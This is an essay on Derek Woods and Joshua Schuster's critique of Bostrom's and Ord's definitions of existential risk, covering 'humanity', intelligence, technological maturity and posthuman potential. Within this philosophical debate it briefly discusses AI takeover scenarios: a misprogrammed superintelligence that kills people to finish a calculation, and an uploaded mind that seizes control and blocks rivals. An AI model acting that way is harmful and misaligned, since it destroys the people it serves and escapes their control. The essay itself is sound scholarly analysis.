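# Derek Woods on "humanity" and "human potential" in existential risk studies

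## The definition of existential risk that Woods and Schuster criticise

Existential risk studies is a field of research on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as nuclear war, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence. Much of the field uses a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002, or one close to it. Joshua Schuster, a literary scholar, and Derek Woods, a scholar of media and the environment, dispute that definition in *Calamity Theory* (2021). They ask who belongs to the "humanity" at risk, and what its "potential" consists of. Bostrom answers both questions by looking beyond the present human species to far more capable beings who might one day succeed it. Schuster and Woods see no good reason to measure the loss from a catastrophe against that future.

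### Bostrom's definition of 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half is about extinction, though Bostrom does not mean only the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. "Earth-originating intelligent life" takes in humans together with any intelligent successors they may have, biological or artificial. The second half is about survivors, who go on living but lose for good most of what they could have become. A worldwide dark age would not qualify if it eventually lifted, since humanity would get its prospects back, and neither would a small loss, however lasting. (Bostrom reaches the definition by way of a grid that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly.)

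"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people who ran it had to act on the knowledge they had.

He then divided existential risks into four classes. Their names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", where the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang.

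A **bang** is a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. Bostrom ranked possible bangs roughly by likelihood. He put the misuse of nanotechnology first, describing a scenario in which someone releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that eat or poison the biosphere. Nuclear war came second and runaway global warming last.

In a **crunch**, human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity". Bostrom used this word for a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might become, with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. One of his examples of a crunch is a world government under a religious or ecological movement that halts technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow.

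A **shriek** is a future in which some form of posthumanity does arrive, but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Suppose someone copies a human mind onto a computer, and the copy improves its own intelligence so fast that nobody can catch up. If the copy then stops everyone else from doing the same, the posthuman world reflects the selfish preferences of that one mind.

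A **whimper** also begins with a posthuman civilization, which then changes slowly and irrevocably until the things we value are gone or almost gone. Bostrom's main example is evolution among artificial minds. These minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that spent resources on anything unproductive, which he calls hobbyists, would quickly lose ground to those that did not. Nothing guarantees that the winners would do anything we care about, or even that they would be conscious.

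So three of the four classes, all except the bang, refer to posthumanity. One odd consequence is that if people lived contentedly for a million years at roughly the present level of technology, and never got further, that would be a crunch. Bostrom accepts this. He lists "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves too hard, as an existential disaster. He uses the point to defend technology against the charge of creating existential risk, arguing that without technology, humanity's chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. But as he says himself, that is true because of how he has defined the term, so a critic who rejects the definition need not accept the defence.

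The vocabulary has a history in transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. But his 2002 paper is only partly an argument for becoming posthuman. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. He also admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable. He noted, without resolving the problem, that if this includes the survival of people now alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away might count as a shriek, because almost all of them would be dead by then.

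The definition's wording matters in practice because Bostrom attached a rule of thumb to it, which he named maxipok: maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a guide to priorities and did not claim that it overrides every other moral aim. Even so, anyone who follows it uses the definition to decide which catastrophes to prioritize.

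### Why extinction stands apart

The usual argument for treating extinction as its own category comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argues that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thinks most people believe the opposite. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be to come, and only the war that kills everyone is certain to prevent it.

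Bostrom estimates how many future lives could be lost. His cautious estimate supposes that the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. If lives have positive value, their value adds up, and it makes no difference when they occur, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. When he also assumes that people will settle space and that human minds will run as software, the total rises to 10⁵² lives or more. Those two assumptions account for the entire increase, a factor of 10³⁶.

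Not everyone accepts the ethics behind the sum. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. The implications are less clear on a "person-affecting" view, on which what matters is how an outcome affects particular people. Bostrom also cites Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Extinction would end that project, so this reason for thinking it bad does not depend on the sum.

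Parfit's comparison, however, is about people dying out, and it works even for ordinary humans living on Earth as it is. It supports the first half of Bostrom's definition. Bostrom needs a further premise about how much more value advanced technology could create to put a long human future without posthumans in the same category as extinction.

### Technological maturity and the later wordings

Bostrom makes that premise explicit in his 2013 paper. He now describes an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He says he uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent life because the biological idea of a species does not necessarily match what we value. By "intelligent" he means capable of language, science, technology and cumulative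 culture.

Technological maturity replaces posthumanity in the definitions of the classes. A technologically mature civilization has capabilities that give it "a level of economic productivity and control over nature" close to the highest that is feasible. Bostrom expects such a civilization could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build both emulations of human brains and wholly artificial superintelligent minds. It would count as mature if it could do these things quickly, even if it never did them. Bostrom values technological maturity because it would let a civilization gather far more matter and energy and turn them more efficiently into, for instance, vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

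The new classes are these:

| Class | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A nuclear war kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines that lack consciousness replace biological minds |
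| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials arrive |

In 2002 Bostrom defined three of his four classes of existential risk by reference to posthumanity. In 2013 he defined all four by reference to technological maturity, including extinction, which is "premature" if it happens before humanity reaches maturity. A civilization that matured, realised a reasonably large part of its potential and died out only when the universe ran down would be, in Bostrom's phrase, an existential success. He also notes that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes, whereas calling a future flawed or ruined takes a value judgement. That is correct as far as it goes, but classing stagnation as a catastrophe is already a value judgement, and Schuster and Woods attack that judgement when they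 object to technological maturity as a goal.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known short definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and from an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays locked in a terrible form. His definition includes neither posthumanity nor technological maturity. He uses "humanity" to mean more than the human species, though a reader could easily miss this from the definition alone. In a passage that appears in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a blog post for Convergence Analysis, a research group in the field, he explains that the word should also cover any new kinds of moral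 agent that humans give rise to. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and he adds that the effects of human action on animals and the environment count as well.

Greaves treats the definitions of Bostrom and Ord as essentially equivalent and finds that most of the current literature defines existential catastrophe through lost potential. Potential is hard to define, and Greaves concludes that the term is useful only if it means expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Two other definitions fail to count a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown as an existential catastrophe, though it looks like a clear case of one. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not reduce humanity's potential, because that future would remain possible.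 The same problem arises if potential is the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as it can from now on, because the trouble with a permanent dictatorship is that humanity will not act well.

If that is right, the word "potential" does not imply any particular future. Someone who thought posthuman life worthless could apply Ord's formula with their own estimates of value and get a very different list of catastrophes from Bostrom's. This somewhat weakens the complaint that the definition is itself transhumanist. It also means that the argument has to be about the values people put into the formula, which is what Schuster and Woods want to argue about.

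### Woods, Schuster and *Calamity Theory*

Woods started in forestry and ecology, moved into English literature and philosophy, took a doctorate in English at Rice University, and was teaching English at the University of British Columbia when the book came out. He is now in communication studies and media arts at McMaster University in Ontario. In a 2014 essay, he had already questioned the habit of treating the human species as a single actor. Schuster teaches English at Western University, also in Ontario, and had been working for about a decade on the extinction of animals and humans. He came across Bostrom while trying to read everything he could find on extinction.

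Woods and Schuster told this story on The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology, in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. (The transcript swaps their names in the introductions, so Woods's years in forestry appear under Schuster's name.) Woods says Schuster was the project's first author and took the lead. Much of Woods's own curiosity was about the field's funding. Technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn had put millions into it, and he thought studying it could teach him something about "the ideology of Silicon Valley".

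The University of Minnesota Press published *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* in October 2021 in Forerunners: Ideas First, a series of short books. It is 137 pages long and has three chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. Schuster and Woods write as "we", so the book's arguments belong to both of them. The arguments described below come from the third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, and from what Schuster and Woods said about the book on the podcast.

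On The Good Robot, Woods describes a fast-changing field in which many people now do policy-relevant risk analysis and have little use for "this extreme model". The book concentrates on the early philosophical version, found in Bostrom and Ord. Woods thinks this version is still worth attacking because most people hear of existential risk through lectures and magazine articles that mainly present it.

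## Who counts as humanity: from Woods's 2014 essay to the 2021 book

In *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene*, Woods (2014) disputed the common idea that the human species has altered the climate, arguing that the species is the wrong thing to blame. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present stretch of Earth's history, in which human activity acts as a geological force. "Humanity" is also a problem in *Calamity Theory* (2021), the book Woods wrote with Schuster, which is about who would suffer a disaster rather than who causes one.

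### Scale variance and the human species

Woods begins with what he calls scale variance, the idea that different physical constraints hold at different scales, so things do not simply enlarge or shrink. Giants are the standard example. Hart (2021), discussing which fictional creatures could exist, explains the example with the square-cube law. Multiplying every length in a body by *k* multiplies its volume by *k*³ but the cross-section of its bones by only *k*². A person scaled up to ten times the height would therefore weigh 1,000 times as much but have leg bones with only 100 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry ten times the usual load. A giant who could stand would need legs of a different shape, rather than simply being an enlarged person.

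Woods contrasts examples from biology, ecology and engineering with *Powers of Ten*, a 1977 film by the designers Ray and Charles Eames. In *The Cosmic Zoom*, Horton (2023) describes how the film opens on two picnickers in a field, zooms out to the entire universe, then zooms in until the nucleus of a single carbon atom fills the frame. Because the zoom is smooth, only size seems to change. Woods thinks this is false of the physical world, and that people make the same mistake with concepts.

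In a passage that Horton quotes, Woods asks, "Is the concept of the human scalable?" At an everyday scale, we know roughly what a human is: someone who wants things, does things and can be blamed for them. To say that "the human species" heats the planet is to apply this same concept at a planetary scale. Woods thinks that the cause at that scale is instead "the sum of terraforming assemblages composed of humans, nonhuman species, and technics". (Terraforming means remaking a planet's surface or atmosphere.) The beef industry would be one such assemblage, with its ranchers, cattle, feed crops, trucks and freezers. Woods argues that naming the species as the cause hides how climate change actually comes about.

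*Introduction: On Scientific Exactitude and Literary Relationality*, the essay on climate fiction that quotes this definition, illustrates what gets hidden with a scene from Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behaviour*. An activist reads a list of green pledges, ending with a pledge to fly less, to Dellarobia, a poor woman in rural Appalachia. He suggests taking her own containers to restaurants, but she has not eaten in one for over two years, and he suggests eating less red meat when she is trying to get her family more of it.

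The same essay quotes the critic Timothy Morton for the opposing view, that humans caused the environmental disaster, "not jellyfish, not dolphins, not coral". That is true, but it does not follow that every human is to blame, and Dellarobia hardly is. Woods goes further than this point about unequal blame, since he also wants to count cattle and machines as part of the agent. One can accept that blame is unequal and still think that only the people in the assemblage are responsible for anything.

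Woods later extended the method to time, in *Scale Critique for the Anthropocene, Part Two* (2022), and was still working on it in a 2025 lecture in Berlin. He does not mention the 2014 essay when he discusses existential risk on The Good Robot, so any link between the two is an inference, and a limited one. Responsibility for a disaster can be very unequal, but if an engineered virus kills everyone, it is no mistake about scale to say that the species was the victim. Scale critique applies better to the other half of Bostrom's definition, where people survive but humanity loses its potential, because the idea of a single potential shared by eight billion people is much less clear than the idea of one person's potential.

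### What exactly is at risk

On the podcast, Woods complains that writers on existential risk sometimes worry about Earth-originating intelligent life, sometimes about humans and sometimes about civilization. He asks, "what is it that we're trying to protect?"

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk by its effect on "Earth-originating intelligent life". In the next sentence the danger is to "humankind as a whole", and in the one after that it is to "the course of human civilization". A page later he discusses "the long-term fate of our species". The choice of term makes no difference in most of his scenarios, since an event such as a large enough asteroid impact would destroy all four.

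It does make a difference when the cause of extinction is itself intelligent. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this as a bang, which he defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. But the machine is intelligent, originated on Earth, and survives. The scenario is a bang only if "intelligent life" implicitly means humans, or at least something more like us than this machine is. Bostrom could reclassify it as a case of lost potential, but he didn't class it that way. So Woods has found a flaw in the definition, and it affects the risk the field is best known for.

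In a related remark, Woods finds it ironic that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem" for these writers, who fear that it will kill us and also hope to become it. This point is weaker, because one can consistently want a good version of something and fear a bad one, as Woods more or less grants.

Greaves sees the same problem with the unit and changes the definition to fix it. She rejects the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, because it would be no cause for concern if our descendants merely evolved until biologists classed them as a new species. Replacement by enhanced posthumans or artificial intelligence would not have to be a catastrophe either, if they had the properties that make humans matter. She names two such properties, intelligence and sentience (the capacity for well-being). Location doesn't matter, since people thriving on other planets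 would not be extinct. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", then considers broader definitions because this one leaves out disasters that people survive.

Adding "sentient" excludes the giant calculator, assuming that it feels nothing. Ord settles what "humanity" means by stipulating that it covers any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Neither change would satisfy Schuster and Woods, because both make explicit that what is worth protecting need not be human. *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a short statement Schuster wrote for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg, calls Bostrom's wording strange because it specifies neither human life nor all life. Greaves would answer that this is deliberate. The dispute is then about what has value, so better wording won't resolve it.

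### Intelligence as the test

Schuster and Woods object that if survival matters because of intelligence, then whose survival matters depends on intelligence. They take this objection largely from the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook's essay "Lives Worth Living: Extinction, Persons, Disability". As they present her argument, Bostrom defines humanity by an ability rather than by membership of a species, so only the loss of that ability counts as extinction, and the destruction of a people is "merely" genocide. Colebrook thinks that anyone who reasons this way will end up ranking more intelligent lives above others. She adds that Bostrom does not reflect on the long record of violence and expropriation by people who believed in their own superior intelligence.

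Schuster and Woods accept Colebrook's account of how Bostrom ranks intelligence, but not all of her argument. She distrusts any philosophy that aims at indefinite survival, and she extends that distrust to the existential tradition, which they want to defend. Heidegger, for instance, held that humans have a world to care about, that animals are "poor in world" and that stones have none, which is another ranking. Schuster and Woods reply that everyone, including Colebrook, reasons with some calculation and some wish to persist. Durable institutions of justice also have to calculate when they weigh rights against each other. Schuster and Woods would keep calculation as a tool for assessing existential risks while criticising heavy reliance on statistical models.

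They would also keep the word "intelligence" and widen it to include ecological, emotional and ethical kinds. On the podcast, Schuster asks why caring for the planet shouldn't count as superintelligence. Woods thinks transhumanists are extreme humanists, because they take one human trait, rationality, and multiply it. He prefers a posthumanism that treats the concept of the human as the problem, on the grounds that the concept separates us from the relations with bodies, tools and other species that make us what we are.

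Schuster and Woods write that Bostrom never really defines intelligence. This is not quite fair, since he explains "intelligent" in his 2013 paper as capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This sets a threshold for a kind of life, and doesn't imply that a clever person's life is worth more than another's. Someone can think it uniquely bad for all such life to end without ranking the people who live it by worth, so Colebrook's conclusion needs a further premise.

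Greaves comes closer to supplying one. In her account, intelligence matters mainly for what it makes possible, such as larger populations, higher living standards and perhaps the settlement of space. Sentience matters because humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. This answers the charge that intelligence is the highest value. But it ranks species by capacity, and beings with a greater capacity than ours would presumably rank above us. The disagreement over whether that is sinister or simply correct is a moral one. The history of bad rankings is a reason to be careful with new ones, though it doesn't show that every comparison of capacities is false.

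### Genocide and the grid of risks

Bostrom reaches his definition by sorting risks on two scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and intensity is how badly each member of it would suffer. (Probability is a third dimension, which he leaves off the grid.)

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
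| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal outcome either annihilates its targets or does them such lasting harm that they lose most of their chance of "the sort of life they aspire to". For one person, that could mean death, severe brain injury or life in prison. For a people, Bostrom's examples are permanent enslavement and genocide, and he notes that genocide annihilated several Indian nations. Genocide therefore has the highest intensity on the grid and falls outside existential risk only because of its scope.

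On The Good Robot, Woods objects that this view makes past genocides and the famines of the British Empire secondary, as blips on the way to something cosmic, and that the language can offend even people whose own families were not the victims. He has a point about the language. Bostrom lists disasters including both world wars, smallpox and AIDS, and calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He writes that they have not significantly affected the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of our species. The second claim looks shaky by Bostrom's own account, because the Second World War produced the atomic bomb, whose first test he counts as the first man-made existential risk.

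But Bostrom also answers part of the objection in advance. Calling a disaster endurable, he writes, is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He says a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable for humanity, because humanity could recover, but could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. So the grid accounts for the possibility that one people's world ends while the rest of the world goes on.

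Woods cites Kyle Powys Whyte, an Indigenous environmental scholar, who finds it strange that settlers now worry so much about apocalypse when Indigenous people have been living through one for centuries. Woods concludes that anyone who speculates about the future should also do history, and should use it to "nuance and politicise" the definition. That history would also be useful as evidence. Bostrom argues that humanity has had no practice with existential risks and so cannot learn from trial and error. This is true of the species as a whole, but many peoples have faced terminal disasters, and their survivors know something about how societies collapse and what can outlast them.

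As an example, Schuster describes a lecture he attended in which a well-known scholar of existential risk suggested studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster points out that many such volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and he heard nothing about asking for their consent. This is species-level thinking in practice, because the plan is meant to benefit humanity as a whole and the people next to the volcano are counted only as part of that whole.

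None of this shows that the definition should include genocide. A term for disasters that affect everyone has to exclude those that don't, just as "pandemic" excludes a local outbreak. The disagreement is over which disasters should take priority. Bostrom's maxipok rule gives no reason to prevent a genocide that poses no lasting threat to humanity as a whole. It is only a rule of thumb, so there are still other reasons to prevent one. But the rule influences where people direct attention and money, and Woods is entitled to ask what gets less of both as a result.

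The 2014 essay suggests a different objection to the grid, though applying it here is an inference. Like *Powers of Ten*, the grid moves smoothly from a person to a people to all of humankind, applying one idea at every scale. Bostrom explains a terminal outcome by what its victims aspire to. Yet he also counts people living contentedly forever without reaching posthumanity as an existential disaster, even though they would have the sort of life they aspire to. He could reply that they would want more if they knew what they were missing, but that reply needs a further argument about what is good for them. This objection is to the definition itself and does not depend on one's view of priorities.

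### Animals and value alignment

Animals hardly appear in the 2002 paper. Bostrom classifies threats to biodiversity as global but endurable, and he leaves biodiversity loss off his list of bangs because he thinks it too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Schuster and Woods complain that he considers ecosystems and animals only to the extent that they matter to humans and, later, posthumans.

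Schuster gives two further reasons for including animals. Animal extinctions are the obvious place to learn how extinction works, and the loss of animals increases the dangers to people. He also cites the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who argues that animal extinctions always go together with some form of human oppression. Bostrom could accept the first two reasons without changing his definition, since they make animals useful for predicting and preventing human extinction. Objecting to the definition itself requires holding that animals matter for their own sake.

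Greaves shows how to count animals for their own sake and keep the focus on humanity. Her account of the value of humanity's future includes the effects on other creatures that can fare well or badly. She says that she does not mean to belittle conservation by comparing human extinction with that of other species. But counting animals could lead to the conclusion that early human extinction would be a good thing overall, which Schuster and Woods might not welcome. Greaves notes that some philosophers hold this view because they think humans do so much harm to other species. Anyone who wants animals at the centre of the subject needs to answer their argument.

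The last objection concerns value alignment, the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to act on human values. Schuster and Woods call Bostrom's later work on this astute, but doubt that there is one set of human values to encode. People disagree about the standards, aims and methods of morality, and they have no consistent alignment with animals either.

The disagreement matters a great deal for who gets to decide what a powerful machine should do, but it is a separate problem from the one in Bostrom's calculator example. People with very different moralities would all object to a machine that killed them to finish a sum, so engineers could avoid the worst alignment failures without settling the disagreement, and settling it would not guarantee alignment. The point about animals is harder to set aside. Schuster suggests that our conflicts with other species are a good place to study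 the conflicts we might have with machines. A machine that faithfully copied our present values would also copy the ones reflected in how we now treat animals.

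## What counts as humanity's potential: technological maturity and the posthuman future

Schuster and Woods also object to the goal by which Bostrom measures lost potential. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* argues roughly that Bostrom counts survival without ever reaching technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and that reaching maturity partly means overcoming human mortality and fallibility. On this reading, people who stay mortal and fallible forever have failed, much as they would have by dying out. Schuster and Woods write, "It would be an existential failure to remain merely human."

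In Bostrom's 2013 paper, however, maturity depends on what a civilization could do. If its members knew how to stop ageing but all chose to grow old, it could still be mature. Under the 2013 definition, then, being unable to change is a failure. Schuster and Woods don't distinguish this from choosing not to change.

This defends Bostrom only partly. Most of the value in his largest estimate comes from minds running as software across space, so by that estimate a mature civilization that stayed biological and on Earth would lose almost all the value it could have had. His 2002 paper is also closer to what Schuster and Woods describe, because in it he counts even a contented future without posthumanity as a "crunch".

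### Finitude and care

Schuster and Woods find it strange that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. In philosophy the word belongs to a tradition that starts from the lived, embodied existence of particular people who know they will die. Thinkers in this tradition treat birth and death as more than biological facts. They are conditions that people have to make sense of, and meaning comes from doing so without any guarantee that a life or a project will last. Heidegger called the resulting involvement with oneself, with others and with the world "care". (Schuster and Woods prefer the versions in Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about gender and race. They complain that Heidegger's human being has no sex, no race and no parents, and doesn't eat.)

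They argue that Bostrom's long-term proposals would "de-existentialize the human" by replacing a precarious way of life with a more predictable and intelligent one. They compare this to playing chess against a program that always wins, where it is no longer clear that there is a game. They also argue that if a superintelligence could create and eliminate species and ecosystems as needed, nothing would be fragile in the way that calls for care.

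But care may not require lives as short as ours. Bostrom's posthumans would live much longer than we do, but they would not necessarily be immortal. A parent who expected to live for a thousand years could still lose a child. Average life expectancy has more than doubled in the past two centuries, and nobody thinks people care less as a result. Schuster and Woods themselves insist that even transhuman minds will have to reckon with the end of the universe. If so, those minds would be finite too, and could presumably care about things for the same reasons we do. The objection works better against a world under total control than against long life or greater intelligence.

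Anders Sandberg informally polled transhumanists and found many of them "clearly existentialist in outlook" and looking for meaning in life. Schuster and Woods, who discuss the poll, think it is self-defeating to use the existential condition to escape from it. Another reading is that people who want more time often want it because of what they care about.

### A million years of ordinary human life

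How successful a future seems depends on what it is compared with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose humanity never reaches technological maturity, but ten billion people at a time live good, century-long lives on Earth for a million years. That makes 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁴ lives. Suppose also that a posthuman civilization spread across many stars would contain 10²⁰ equally good lives. The human future is an enormous success compared with extinction this century, but it contains only a millionth of the lives in the posthuman future, so by that standard 99.9999% of what was possible has been lost.

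Now suppose humanity has about a 50% chance of going extinct soon. If it survives, it will almost certainly become the million-year society, with a very small chance of reaching the posthuman future instead. Governments can sign a treaty that guarantees the million-year society and permanently rules out the posthuman future. Would signing it be a catastrophe?

If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, then it is, because the best possible future shrinks from 10²⁰ lives to 10¹⁴. Greaves prefers to ask about expected value. In her version, an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where that value is the difference between what we could expect and what we would get if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. She suggests 90% as a "large fraction", though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. On this measure the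 answer depends on how likely the posthuman future was to begin with:

| Chance of the posthuman future without the treaty | Expected lives without the treaty | Expected lives with the treaty | Result of signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | About 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | Expected value doubles |
| One in a hundred | About 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | Expected value falls by 99.99% |

So at odds of one in a billion, the same treaty destroys nearly all of humanity's potential yet doubles the expected value of its future. Greaves's dictatorship is the opposite case, because the best future remains possible but very unlikely.

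Greaves's measure therefore gives critics of the posthuman standard limited support, because a wonderful future that was never likely is no great loss. With these numbers, though, signing the treaty lowers the expected value if the posthuman future has a better than one in two million chance of happening. So anyone who accepts that the posthuman future is a million times better can prefer the treaty only if they are extremely sure that future won't happen.

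Bostrom's maxipok rule is even more extreme if applied literally. Since permanent stagnation is an existential disaster, the treaty reduces the chance of an "okay" outcome from one in a billion to zero. Governments following the rule would refuse to sign and accept a 50% chance of extinction. Following a rule of thumb would be a mistake here.

All of this assumes that a million times as many lives are a million times as valuable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people and suggests that, intuitively, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If value has an upper limit, a long and happy human future might already be close to it, and very little value might be lost under the treaty. Schuster and Woods don't make this argument, since they distrust extending such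 calculations to cosmic scales at all. But it would help their case, because it supports a similar conclusion without any claim about finitude.

### A duty to leave a world, but not a perfect one

Schuster and Woods draw their own alternative largely from Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who studied with Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that technology had changed ethics by giving people the power to destroy or remake the human condition, which earlier moral philosophers could assume would stay the same. He concluded that we must leave later generations a world fit for human life, with people in it who are able to take responsibility themselves. In his view, we have no duty to make those people perfect, end all suffering or create utopia. Schuster and Woods quote his claim that "Only for the changeable and the perishable can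 one be responsible."

By this standard the million-year society is a success, and extinction is still a catastrophe. Jonas's position therefore matches the half of Bostrom's definition that Parfit's comparison supports, without requiring technological maturity. But Jonas still judges what kind of future is good enough. He wants the world inhabited by "a mankind worthy of the human name", which requires someone to decide who is worthy of that name.

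Jonas would probably reject the treaty as well. Schuster and Woods take from him a ban on making permanent existential decisions on behalf of future generations, and a treaty that rules out posthumanity for all time is such a decision. They also agree that nobody is obliged to keep humans unchanged forever. Jonas's argument therefore supports caution about becoming posthuman, but not forbidding it forever.

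Schuster and Woods take "ecological existentialism" from the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who developed it in work on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. In *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011), Rose describes life as a kinship among species with "no telos, no deus ex machina to rescue us", which means no final goal and no last-minute saviour. Humans keep redefining themselves through relations with other living things. Schuster and Woods like that this is open to everyone now and needs no trillion-dollar industry. Without a final goal, humanity also can't fall short of one, such as technological maturity. But Rose's idea offers little help in deciding, say, whether to spend money on asteroids or on pandemics.

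### Brassier, the human condition and the death of the sun

The philosopher Ray Brassier advocates what he calls Left Prometheanism, the use of technology to remake the human condition for the sake of a more just world. He asks, "What exactly is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts?" Existential philosophers tend to think it unwise to disturb the balance between what humans are given and what they make of it. Brassier denies that such a balance exists, since tools, machines and other species have always shaped human life.

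Schuster and Woods concede that Heidegger overstated human independence, and they don't want to treat nature as something pristine that nobody may alter. One of their replies to Brassier is that, as a nihilist about purpose, he can't turn the pursuit of reason into a new purpose that obliges us to change ourselves. At most, this shows that we aren't obliged to change ourselves, which doesn't answer Brassier's question of why we shouldn't.

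They have a better answer, based on irreversibility. Brassier wants people to be free to revise their condition, but the technologies that would let them do so might escape human control. No one could then revise those technologies, however rational their builders were. The argument doesn't depend on the idea that death gives life meaning. It also applies to Bostrom, who has the same worry in his shriek scenarios.

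Brassier, following Jean-François Lyotard, argues that our certain extinction already cancels the meaning people find in their lives, because the sun will die and the universe will eventually run down. Schuster and Woods answer partly by doubting the science. They object to resting so much on a speculative theory of the remote future, and they mention cosmologists such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, who favour models of a universe without a beginning or an end. This is the weaker part of their answer, because the sun will die whichever cosmological theory is right. They could have said that things can matter without lasting forever, which they already believe about finite lives.

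They also use Brassier's point against existential risk researchers, who "seem to ignore the inevitable". That is unfair to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that humanity may one day exhaust the resources of the reachable universe, and that such an ending might be the best we can hope for. He excluded it from existential risk for that reason. Greaves likewise restricts her definition to premature extinction because the universe will end eventually.

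### How far ahead to look

Jonas wanted a world fit for people "through all future time". Schuster and Woods instead suggest that it might be better to frame political theories around arbitrary, middle-length timescales. Their example is the hundred thousand years of *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a repository in Finland that has to keep nuclear waste sealed off for that long. They distinguish this from planning how to care for one another over shorter periods and from speculating about how life or the universe might end.

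Woods also discusses the film outside the book, in a chapter devoted to it, *Geomedia and Michael Madsen's Into Eternity* (2021), and in his 2022 essay on scale and time. In the essay, he warns against seeing deep time as "sublime, numerical, and continuous", and asks how well a story's timeframe fits the timescale of the things it is about. The essay suggests a better reason for choosing a hundred thousand years than the book gives. The waste stays dangerous for about that long, so a physical process sets the period and it isn't really arbitrary. By contrast, Bostrom's estimates extend one calculation from a billion years on Earth to software minds across space, as if only the number changed.

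A middle-length horizon is more plausible as a limit on what anyone can usefully plan for than as a limit on whose lives matter. People born after it matter no less, and Schuster and Woods give no argument to the contrary. The horizon also leaves most of the case for preventing extinction intact. If ten billion people were alive at any time over a hundred thousand years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

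### Keeping options open

Bostrom has a reply in his 2013 paper, which argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. On this argument, permanent stagnation is bad whether or not posthuman life would be better, because it removes options that a later, wiser humanity might have wanted.

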